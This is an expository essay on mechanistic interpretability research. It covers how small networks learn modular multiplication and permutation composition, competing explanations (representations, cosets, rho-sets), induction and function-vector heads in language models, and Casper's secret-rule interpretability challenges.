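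In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) gave formulas, using the discrete logarithm, for the exact weights of a network that multiplies. They then trained networks to multiply modulo 97, sorted the weights by logarithm, took the Fourier transform and found that the neurons had become periodic. Nguyen credits them with the formulas but says they analysed their networks with the transform for addition. This seems to be a mistake, because their paper describes the sorting step. Their networks were simpler than Nguyen's, with neurons that square their inputs and no attention, so Nguyen's later work still adds the case of a standard transformer.

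A month later, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) published a version without waves in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They calculated which combinations of inputs most affect a trained model's output and displayed the result as a square grid. For addition modulo 61, the grid had clear diagonal stripes. For multiplication, they saw no obvious pattern until they sorted the rows and columns by logarithm, which revealed the same stripes. They found this in both neural networks and kernel machines, an older kind of model that makes predictions by measuring how similar a new input is to the training examples. The stripes are closely related to the waves, because the Fourier transform simplifies grids in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, but someone can see the stripes without knowing that.

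Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks on inputs transformed with a random striped grid, sorted by logarithm in the case of multiplication. With 17.5% of the possible pairs to learn from, these networks reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000. This structure therefore makes the task much easier to learn, which is some reason to think that networks rely on it. However, the experiment did not test whether a network that has learned in the ordinary way does so.

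The discrete logarithm is in number theory textbooks, but the researchers who proposed the "all frequencies" reading had not thought to apply it here. Those who did apply it got the idea from the task. Mallinar and colleagues explain that the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, and they had already seen stripes for addition, so they had good reason to expect stripes after sorting. Only researchers who know what the network computes can get the idea this way.

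### What one can see without it

A researcher who had never heard of a discrete logarithm could still have learned a fair amount about the multiplying network. Nguyen applied singular value decomposition to the embedding and found an effective rank of 10.3, which means roughly that the embedding uses ten of a possible 112 directions. The four waves account for seven of these (two for each frequency, except for the alternating one, which has no sine). The decomposition requires no group theory, and it shows that the embedding is much simpler than one with a flat spectrum.

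An attentive person might even learn about discrete logarithms from the decomposition. Suppose it isolated a wave of frequency 1 in a network that multiplies modulo 7. A plot of the wave's two directions would put the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and someone might notice that each number is three times the one before it, modulo 7. Real embeddings are harder to interpret. When Nguyen plotted the components in ordinary order, all of them looked like noise.

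Furuta and colleagues took a transformer that had learned to multiply, froze its attention and neuron layers, and trained only a new embedding and new output weights to do addition. With a small training set, this network learned faster than one that started from scratch, and layers from an addition network helped with multiplication too. Transplanting the embedding instead hindered learning. One would expect these results if the two kinds of network differ mainly in how they label the numbers, and Furuta and colleagues suggested that the algorithm might be transferable. The results are only a weak hint of this, however, because layers from a network that had learned subtraction did not help even with subtraction.

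Mallinar and colleagues found that researchers can also detect progress during training without the right concept. They compared the grid of important inputs at each stage of training with the grid at the end, whereas Nanda and colleagues had tracked known frequencies for addition. The similarity rose steadily while the test error stayed flat, and the comparison required no sorting. However, it does require the finished network, and a rising similarity score does not show what is forming.

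So without the right order, researchers could notice that the multiplying network had structure, that it shared something with the adding network and that it was building this up gradually, but they could not say what the structure was. The danger was that the flat spectrum looked like an answer. "Multiplication uses all frequencies" is a definite statement, and true of the ordinary Fourier transform, so a researcher who reaches it has less reason to keep looking than one who finds only noise and knows that something is missing.

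### Shuffles, cosets and representations

The dispute about permutations is different because both teams found clear structure. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways. These rearrangements, or shuffles, form a group in which combining two shuffles means doing one and then the other. The order matters. With three cards A, B and C, swapping the first two slots and then the last two gives B, C, A. Reversing the order of the swaps gives C, A, B.

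A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in slot 5 where it is form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row still leaves that card in place. Sorting all 120 shuffles by where they send that card gives five blocks of 24, and each block is a coset of the subgroup. The 60 even shuffles, which take an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. Its two cosets are the even shuffles and the odd shuffles.

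A representation writes each shuffle as a matrix, as the rotation matrices did for clock arithmetic, so that combining shuffles becomes multiplying matrices. For three cards, the obvious matrix for swapping the first two is the one that does this to a column of numbers:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}y\\x\\z\end{pmatrix}$$

A much smaller representation, the sign representation, assigns 1 to every even shuffle and −1 to every odd one. This works because an odd shuffle followed by an odd shuffle is even.

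A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The 5 × 5 matrices that rearrange five cards form a representation that does split, because they all leave a column of five equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction leaves a representation by 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation, which is irreducible. Irreducible representations play the same role for a group as frequencies do for clock arithmetic, and a version of the Fourier transform uses them. The group of five-card shuffles has seven irreducible representations and 156 subgroups.

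### Two algorithms for one network

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles, *a* and *b*, a network must pick out the combined shuffle *ab* from the 120 possibilities. It has an embedding for each input, one layer of neurons and a set of output weights. The researchers came to the task with a theory. They thank two acquaintances for a conversation at a party that connected the task to representation theory, and credit one of them, Sam Marks, with the core idea of the algorithm.

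According to this algorithm, the embeddings turn *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), and the neurons multiply the matrices. The output weights then give each candidate answer *c* the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(abc^{-1})\big)$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, then *abc*⁻¹ does nothing at all. For the matrices that rearrange five cards, the trace counts the cards that stay where they are. This is 5 for the shuffle that does nothing and at most 3 for any other, because no shuffle can move just one card. The standard representation gives one less, so the right answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than 2. The rotations in the adding network are the special case in which the group is a clock.

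Chughtai and colleagues had a good deal of evidence. The sign and standard representations together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible directions, the number those two representations require (one for the sign and 16 for a 4 × 4 matrix). Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard matrices for *ab* raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

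Stander, Yu and colleagues set out to build on this work in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects, and 100 on permutations of six. They first used the Fourier transform for groups, and they too found that the activity was concentrated in particular representations. Then they plotted a histogram of a single neuron's input, before negative values are replaced with zero, across all the permutations. The values fell into a few separate clumps, and were almost constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 elements.

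A histogram with clumps in it would catch most people's attention, whatever mathematics they knew. Matching the clumps to cosets took group theory, and even experts could not tell by eye which subgroup a neuron was using. So they tried all of them. For each neuron *f* and each subgroup *H*, a computer added up the variation that remained inside the cosets and compared it with the total:

$$C_H(f)=\frac{\sum_{gH}\operatorname{Var}\big(f \text{ on } gH\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

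The result is 0 if the neuron is constant on every coset. The search was exhaustive, because mathematicians had long ago listed all 156 subgroups for five objects and all 1,455 for six. For more than 99.2% of neurons, some subgroup gave a value below 1, and for the vast majority of those the value was below a millionth. The search found structure that no person could have picked out, but only because its designers had built the concept of a subgroup into it.

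From these results, Stander and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses no matrix multiplication. For example, a neuron might check whether the card from slot 5 ends up in slot 1. It assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five slots. If the first shuffle sends that card to slot 2, the neuron subtracts slot 2's number. If the second shuffle fills slot 1 from slot 2, the neuron adds the same number, and the total is zero. The total is zero only when the two slots match, meaning the card has moved from slot 5 to slot 1.

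If the second shuffle fills slot 1 from slot 1 instead, the total is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires. If it fills slot 1 from slot 3, the total is 0 − 2 = −2, which the neuron replaces with zero, so it doesn't fire even though the card is somewhere else. A neuron that fires therefore rules out one pair of starting and finishing slots for a card. If it doesn't fire, that pair remains uncertain, but a second neuron with the opposite signs can resolve the uncertainty. There are 25 such pairs, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single shuffle.

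### Why most of the evidence fitted both

The two algorithms take different steps but produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose the right answer sends the cards in slots 1 to 5 to slots 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5, and a wrong candidate sends them to slots 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. They agree about three cards, so they share three of the cosets that record where each card goes. Doing one shuffle and then undoing the other leaves three cards in place, so the trace of the matrix that rearranges the cards is also 3. For these subgroups, counting shared cosets and taking the trace always give the same number. Stander and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, which explains why the network's scores followed the traces so closely.

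The other evidence doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either. If a neuron's input depends only on where one card goes, then apart from a constant it lies entirely within the standard representation. The group Fourier transform will therefore show the standard representation, and an ablation that removes the representation will also remove the information about cosets. Chughtai and colleagues' ablations showed that these parts of the network matter, which both accounts predict.

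Some observations did favour cosets. The output weights of neurons that used the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero between neurons that used different but closely related subgroups, even though such subgroups often belong to the same representation. Stander and colleagues also looked for the matrices and found no sign of them, or of any matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had reported recovering the matrices for *ab* almost exactly from the neurons, so the two papers disagree about a result as well as its interpretation.

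Stander and colleagues then intervened on the networks. The results are averages over the 128 networks for five objects.

| Change to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% |
| Flip the sign of one input only | 0% |
| Make negative values positive instead of zero | 100% |

The sign flips fit both the coset account and matrix multiplication, so they do little to separate the two, though they rule out many other explanations. In the coset account, a neuron depends on two numbers that cancel, and they still cancel if both change sign but not if only one does. If the network multiplies matrices instead, two minus signs disappear in the product, and a single one turns the highest score into the lowest.

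The last intervention is more informative. Stander and colleagues replaced the neurons' activation function, ReLU, with the absolute value, which the network had not been trained with, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account can explain this. On that account, all that matters is whether a neuron's total input is zero, and the absolute value is zero only in that case, whereas ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative. The matrix account gives no reason to expect an improvement, but it does not strictly rule one out, because Chughtai and colleagues never specified in detail how the neurons multiply matrices.

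Even this result supports the coset account less than it seems to. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the account could not describe and got similar results. They conclude that such experiments can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only modest evidence for it.

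Chughtai and colleagues tested their account in several ways, and it passed. But as Stander and colleagues put it, "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data". An experiment separates two explanations only if they predict different results, and nobody had a reason to try the absolute value until someone had thought of cosets. Representation theory had helped researchers find real structure in these networks very quickly, but it also made matrix multiplication the natural interpretation of that structure. Further tests designed with only that interpretation in mind could have kept confirming it.

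Both accounts left some results unexplained. About 12% of the variation in the standard neurons fitted no part of the matrix account, and Chughtai and colleagues guessed that it was a by-product of multiplying with such simple neurons. They were also puzzled that the networks learned the standard representation far more often than a close relative. Both representations use 4 × 4 matrices, so they had expected the choice between them to be random. Stander and colleagues, for the coset account, said that they could not explain why each neuron used only one representation, when functions that are constant on the cosets of a subgroup often involve two or more.

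### Corners that the matrices rearrange

Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on five objects and concluded that each team had described part of the same mechanism. Their account is easiest to picture with three objects, whose six shuffles correspond to the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Each of these can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix that rearranges the triangle's corners. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of vectors that a representation rearranges in this way. For the standard representation of five objects, the smallest ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

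In the networks they could explain, each neuron works with a pair of these vectors, *u* and *v*, and there is at least one neuron for every pair. All the neurons in a set also share a fixed direction, *w*. Together they give a candidate *c* the score

$$-\sum_{u,\,v}\big(u\cdot\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,v\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[w\cdot(u-v)\big]$$

When *c* is the right answer, *a*⁻¹*cb*⁻¹ is the identity, so the matrix leaves each *v* unchanged. If the five vectors have length 1, the product *u* · *v* is 1 when they are the same vector and −¼ otherwise. Pairs with *u* = *v* contribute nothing, because their ReLU term is zero. Every other pair contributes a quarter of its ReLU term, which is the most it can contribute. A wrong answer rearranges the vectors and moves some *v* onto a *u* for which the ReLU term is positive, so that pair subtracts from the score. The right answer therefore scores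 highest, provided *w* makes a different angle with each of the five vectors.

Both earlier descriptions appear in the formula. It contains the matrices of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues saw. The shuffles that leave *v* in place form a subgroup, so each neuron's input is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues saw. The five products of *w* with the vectors are the numbers that their neuron assigned to the slots. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input fits both descriptions exactly when it can be written in terms of a ρ-set.

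They also filled gaps in each account. The matrix account did not explain how the neurons multiply ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*), and on this view they never do. The coset account did not specify the numbers assigned to the slots. This matters because if two slots had the same number, the neuron would be inactive on products that it should rule out. The coset account also did not explain how the neurons work together. The network treats every pair of inputs alike because the neurons share the direction *w*.

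The new account also solved the puzzle about the two four-dimensional representations. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, so a complete set of pairs needs 25 neurons. The smallest for the other representation has 10 vectors, so it needs 100 neurons. More generally, the networks learned representations with smaller ρ-sets more often. This is better evidence than a good fit to the weights, because Chughtai and colleagues had published the puzzle before anyone had thought of ρ-sets.

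Wu and colleagues report that they began by confirming that each neuron belongs to one representation, and wrote its weights as three small matrices. They guessed a relation between the matrices by analogy with Yip and colleagues' work on addition, and it held. They then found that each matrix could be described by a pair of vectors, and a standard clustering program showed that these vectors formed tight clusters. Finally, they checked that the representation rearranges the clusters, as one of them, Jacob Drori, had predicted. They relied heavily on the earlier concepts and partly on a general-purpose tool, but they had to work out and name the unifying idea themselves.

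### Proofs as a test of understanding

Testing one of these networks on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles gives its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of how it works. Wu and colleagues reason that a good explanation should provide a shortcut. Their program takes the network's weights and an interpretation of them, and builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. This proves a lower bound on the real network's accuracy. If the interpretation is wrong, the bound is still valid but will be low.

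The program based on the ρ-set account took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It can save time because the idealised network behaves the same way on all pairs, so checking one is enough. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but proved nothing for roughly half. A similar program based on cosets proved nothing for any network.

That last result does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves judgement, and that they may have made the coset version more pessimistic than necessary. They treat a good bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound as weak evidence against it. They view evidence from interventions the opposite way.

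The failed proofs were still useful because they showed which networks to examine. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks for which the ρ-set program proved nothing departed from the account, either because the direction *w* varied from neuron to neuron or because some of the pairs were missing. This is an improvement on the earlier experiments. Ablations exposed the gap in the matrix account only after there was a rival account to compare it with, but a proof can fail without one. A failed proof still cannot supply the missing idea. All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions, in terms of representations and cosets, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of them.

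## Copying and induction heads: how much prior theory they needed

The best-known mechanism in language models can be described with little more than the idea of copying, whereas describing the networks that add, multiply and combine shuffles takes a fair amount of mathematics. Once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a story, a model is more likely to predict it again, and researchers have worked out how this happens, at least in small models.

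Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the mechanism after analysing language models with at most two layers. These models had attention heads but not the neuron layers found in ordinary transformers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it.

### Where to look and what to move

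At every position *i* in the text, the model holds a list of numbers, *x*ᵢ, which starts out as the embedding of the token there. An attention head gives a score to each position *j* up to and including *i*, converts the scores into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j\qquad\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

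The matrix *W*_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and *W*_OV determines what it moves from them. Programmers normally build each from two smaller matrices because the model then runs faster. Elhage and colleagues multiplied each pair together, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Nanda explained on the AXRP podcast that rotating one matrix in a pair and rotating the other back has no effect, so neither means much on its own.

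For a one-layer model, researchers can expand each of the two matrices into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The looking table gives the score between any two tokens. The moving table shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries. They found that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next.

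They also found a systematic error. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it moves the same information from "keep" whether it attends from "in" or from "at".

The algebra rewrote the weights as a table whose rows and columns were words, so anyone could see that many of the large entries paired a word with itself.

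### A score for copying

Elhage and colleagues wanted a program to detect copying automatically, and for that they needed a definition, which turned out to be hard to give. They settled on a test based on eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the moving table *M* is a combination of tokens, *v*, that the table only multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue:

$$Mv=\lambda v$$

If an eigenvalue λ is positive, attending to the corresponding combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination. A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a table whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive probably copies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a single score by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and about 0 for a random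 table.

Here are three possible heads for a language with only two words, "red" and "blue".

| | Attending to "red" adds | Attending to "blue" adds | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 to red, 1 to blue | 1 to red, 3 to blue | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| Head B | 1 to red, 3 to blue | 3 to red, 1 to blue | 4 and −2 | 0.33 |
| Head C | −1 to red, 2 to blue | −4 to red, 5 to blue | 3 and 1 | 1 |

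Head A copies, and head B favours the other word. Head C gets a perfect score even though attending to "red" makes "red" less likely. Elhage and colleagues warn about such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied according to the eigenvalue test, which agreed with their reading of the tables.

In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that pick up gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model produce the right pronoun or verb form. These heads do not copy individual tokens, but the researchers thought they were copying in some meaningful sense. So they made progress with a loose, everyday concept of copying and an imperfect statistic, which counts against the claim that a researcher needs a full formal theory in advance.

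### Following a repeated name

Elhage and colleagues found a more powerful kind of copying in two-layer models. Their models read "Dursley" as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a story contains the name once and, some sentences later, the model has just read another "D".

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. The position of "urs" then also records that "D" came before it, and the position of "ley" records that "urs" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "D" attends to a position whose preceding token was "D". The token there is "urs", and the head copies it, which raises its score as the next token. After "urs" appears, the same steps lead to "ley". If the text contains no earlier match, the induction head attends to the first token and does almost nothing.

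A single layer of a standard transformer cannot do this, because a head in the first layer scores "urs" without any information about what preceded it. The procedure works for any tokens, including a name the model has never seen, such as the invented "Gigamuru" that Quanta Magazine (2022) used as an example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still gives this pair of heads as the standard account, and adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a different method in GPT-2, where an earlier head passes on the position of the previous "D" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

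### Algebra, pictures and the idea of copying

It is hard to say whether the discovery of induction heads came before the algebraic framework of Elhage and colleagues. They credit Olah with the discovery and say the framework grew out of about a year of conversations and experiments. Nanda told AXRP that he joined Anthropic after the discovery and cannot speak to its history.

The order is clearer for the two-layer model that the researchers analysed in print. They first calculated how much each second-layer head draws on each first-layer head. They examined several second-layer heads because these all drew on the same first-layer head to determine where to look. They then plotted where these heads attended in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and saw them attending to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next, which gave them the hypothesis.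 They tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is no help, and the heads behaved as predicted. Lastly, they checked the eigenvalues, which were strongly positive for both the part of every induction head that determines where it looks and the part that moves information.

In this model, researchers used algebra to find the heads and plots to see what they were doing. They also benefited from a lucky bug in the calculation of which heads draw on which, as Olah later reported. The faulty version responded strongly to the kind of connection that an induction head needs and filtered out others. The corrected diagram is messier and shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

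Someone could probably have found induction heads from plots alone. Nanda points out that if a passage of 30 tokens appears again 100 tokens later, every token in the repeat attends 99 places back, which shows up as a conspicuous diagonal stripe on an attention plot. He also says that people learning the material don't need the eigenvalues and tensor notation in the 2021 paper. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, located their induction heads by plotting attention on the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", but they already knew what to look for.

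Older plots suggest that knowing what copying is may not be enough to recognise an induction head. Olsson and colleagues mention earlier work on translation and speech recognition in which models attended to the word or sound they were about to translate or transcribe. Everyone who looked at the plots from this work knew what copying was, but the resemblance to induction heads became apparent only in retrospect. Many of the plots labelled each step with the model's output instead of its input, which partly hid the pattern.

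Plots also show only half of the mechanism. Researchers had already reported previous-token heads in many language models. Elhage and colleagues argue that one would completely misunderstand such a head without seeing that its output affects which tokens a later head attends to. Researchers could describe what an induction head does in everyday words, but they needed some linear algebra to explain how it works.

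### A definition by behaviour

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues admitted that the original definition of an induction head had been vague. They had found several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had named the cluster by analogy with inductive reasoning. Because they could not analyse the weights of large models in the same way, they redefined an induction head by what it does on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise that token's score. Using random tokens excludes heads that only select an earlier word because it would fit.

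They used this definition to argue that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information), just as induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much on this measure. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could use the preceding token, one-layer models improved too. In small models without neuron layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence for large models, of up to 13 billion weights, was mainly correlational.

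They were surprised by how much some of these heads could do. Nanda recalled the reaction on AXRP as "How is this a thing!" One head, given the same passage in English, French and German, attended from a word in one language to the word that should come next in another. This head scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying. Another head matched templates. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word.

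Early evidence suggested that literal matching did not fully explain induction heads, even in small models. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing an induction head's attention with an exact version of the rule. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head. Allowing matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

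### Heads for tasks and for meanings

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gave a model several worked examples of a task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and measured how much each head contributed to the right answer. Some of the most important heads attended to the examples much as an induction head would, but failed the test on random tokens. Together, the important heads produce a function vector, a compact description of the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

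Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy at tasks they had to learn from ten examples. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but much of that drop came from heads that scored highly on both measures. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random.

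Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with the 2022 result to the choice of measure. In most of their larger models, induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss that Olsson and colleagues had used. Olsson and colleagues had also stated that in-context learning has two meanings and that they were not measuring accuracy at tasks. Readers who thought induction heads explained both meanings were wrong about the more popular one, accuracy at tasks.

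Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. A researcher who named the heads that changed early in training would have called them induction heads, and that name would later have stopped fitting.

The translation head also has a likely explanation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for heads that raise the probability of the token after next, reasoning that such a head carries a whole word and not just its next piece. They called these concept induction heads. In Llama-2-7b, removing them damaged translation and synonym production, but not literal copying. Removing the ordinary, token-level induction heads ruined the copying of nonsense and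 made the model paraphrase sentences it should have repeated.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the concept heads' outputs while the model translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted those outputs while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

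Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from psychologists who study reading. One brain-injured patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot", which suggests that he could reach the meaning without the spelling. So researchers corrected the familiar concept of copying partly by using another concept that people already had.

Researchers are still revising the account of induction heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic" induction heads that work on abstract variables and whose outputs resemble function vectors. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers rely more on induction heads than ordinary models do. Even so, in every design tested, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples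 more than removing induction heads did.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes the original circuit in the terms of older statistical language models, which estimated the next word from counts of short sequences and smoothed the estimates for rare ones. The same two layers can perform a kind of smoothing, and strict matching and counting is the limiting case in which the attention weights are very large. "Copying" was therefore too narrow even for the circuit it first described, but the label was still informative. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in component for copying. They copied better than ordinary models and, on sequences of 128 tokens, had 4 induction heads where ordinary models had 13 to 15.

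### Whether the first name steers later searches

There is some evidence that early success with a familiar concept affects what people look for next. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) still identifies induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) looks for them in speech models, using prefix matching alone instead of the full definition. On AXRP, Nanda described anti-induction heads, which attend in the same way but make the token they attend to less likely. A search that scores only attention cannot distinguish them from induction heads.

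Elhage and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because they made faster progress there than on the neuron layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights and were much harder to interpret. The published successes are therefore a biased sample, as they were with the adding networks.

Researchers could still find where the familiar concept did not apply. The 2022 definition of an induction head was strict enough that some of the heads behind function vectors did not meet it, which gave researchers a reason to treat those heads as something else. They had found the heads by measuring each one's effect on the model's answers, a method that assumes nothing about where a head attends. Ordinary concepts of planning and wanting may be more likely to mislead researchers unless someone can devise equally strict tests for them.

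## Can a mechanism be found by someone who was not told what to look for?

The researchers who explained the adding, multiplying and permuting networks had trained them, so they knew what each one computed. They could also choose tasks they expected to understand. A better test of whether an observer needs the right concept beforehand would hide the task from the observer, or at least turn up something the observer had not expected. Few experiments come close to this, and in most of those the observer still had some help.

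### Two networks with secret rules

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper complains that researchers have made much of their progress on models and tasks they picked for convenience. In February 2023 he published two trained networks without revealing the rules used to label their training data. The challenge was to recover each rule and explain how the network applied it.

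The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper disclosed that it was 95.58% accurate on test images and that the rule was simple, and he supplied one picture, a handwritten 1, as a hint. To find the rule, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, ran principal component analysis on a layer of 200 neurons and plotted each image as a point. The points formed a V with straight arms, and the images in class 0 sat at the corner. Anyone could have noticed this pattern without first guessing the rule.

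They then generated the images that most activated each neuron. The neurons for one arm responded most to a shape like a 1, and those for the other arm responded most to its negative, with light and dark reversed. This gave them the idea of putting Casper's picture on the plot, where it landed at the far end of one arm. The most extreme real image on the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them explain it. But when they tried the negative of Casper's picture, it lined up with that arm perfectly.

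They concluded that the network puts an image in class 1 if it strongly resembles either the picture or its negative. To measure resemblance, they subtracted ½ from each pixel of Casper's picture, multiplied the result by the matching pixel of the image, and added up the products. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Casper's actual rule looks different. It adds up the differences in brightness between the image and the picture, and assigns class 1 to small and large totals and class 0 to medium ones. But the two rules are nearly equivalent. If each image pixel *x* is between 0 and 1, and each pixel *c* of the picture is exactly 0 or 1, then

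$$\sum_i |x_i-c_i| \;=\; \sum_i c_i \;-\; 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i-\tfrac12\right)$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so Casper's distance falls steadily as the solvers' resemblance rises.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn classed 48 neurons as detectors of the 1, 31 as detectors of its negative and the other 121 as useless. When they disabled the detectors of the negative, the network's accuracy fell to chance on images that resembled the negative but barely changed on images that resembled the 1. Disabling the detectors of the 1 had the opposite effect. In a stricter test called causal scrubbing, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on another image that should be equivalent if their account was right. The network gave the same answer as before 93% to 94% of the time.

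The hint made this test less blind. Casper regrets including it and reports that one person used it to find the rule without examining the network's internals. But Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Before they tried the hint, they had already seen the shape of a 1 in the images that most activated the neurons, which supports Casper's view. However, they already knew the concept they needed, the digit 1.

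The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper supplied side-by-side pictures of the correct answers and the network's answers for all pairs. The secret rule was a short program that kept a running score for the numbers *x* and *y*. It added 3 if *x*² was less than 200√*y*, subtracted 2 if *y*² was less than 600√*x*, and then added a number between −5 and 2 that depended on *x*^1.5. It then made one more correction to some low scores, and answered 0 if the final score was negative and 1 otherwise. For the pair 10 and 50, the score is 3 + 2 = 5, so the answer is 1.

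Heimersheim and Hobbhahn examined attention patterns and ablated neurons, among other things, before they made progress. They then found that freezing the attention heads at their average behaviour left about 93% of the answers unchanged. In the frozen network, each input number shifted the activations by a fixed amount in each direction, whatever the other number was. Two directions mattered, and the network answered 1 when the total shift passed a threshold in both. This account reproduced 97.9% of the frozen network's answers and 91.5% of the full network's.

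The pushes amount to four lookup tables, one for each input position and direction. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the picture in compressed form and filled in the gaps from nearby points, so they argued that nobody could recover Casper's formulas from its weights. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", but still wanted to know why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved boundaries in the picture.

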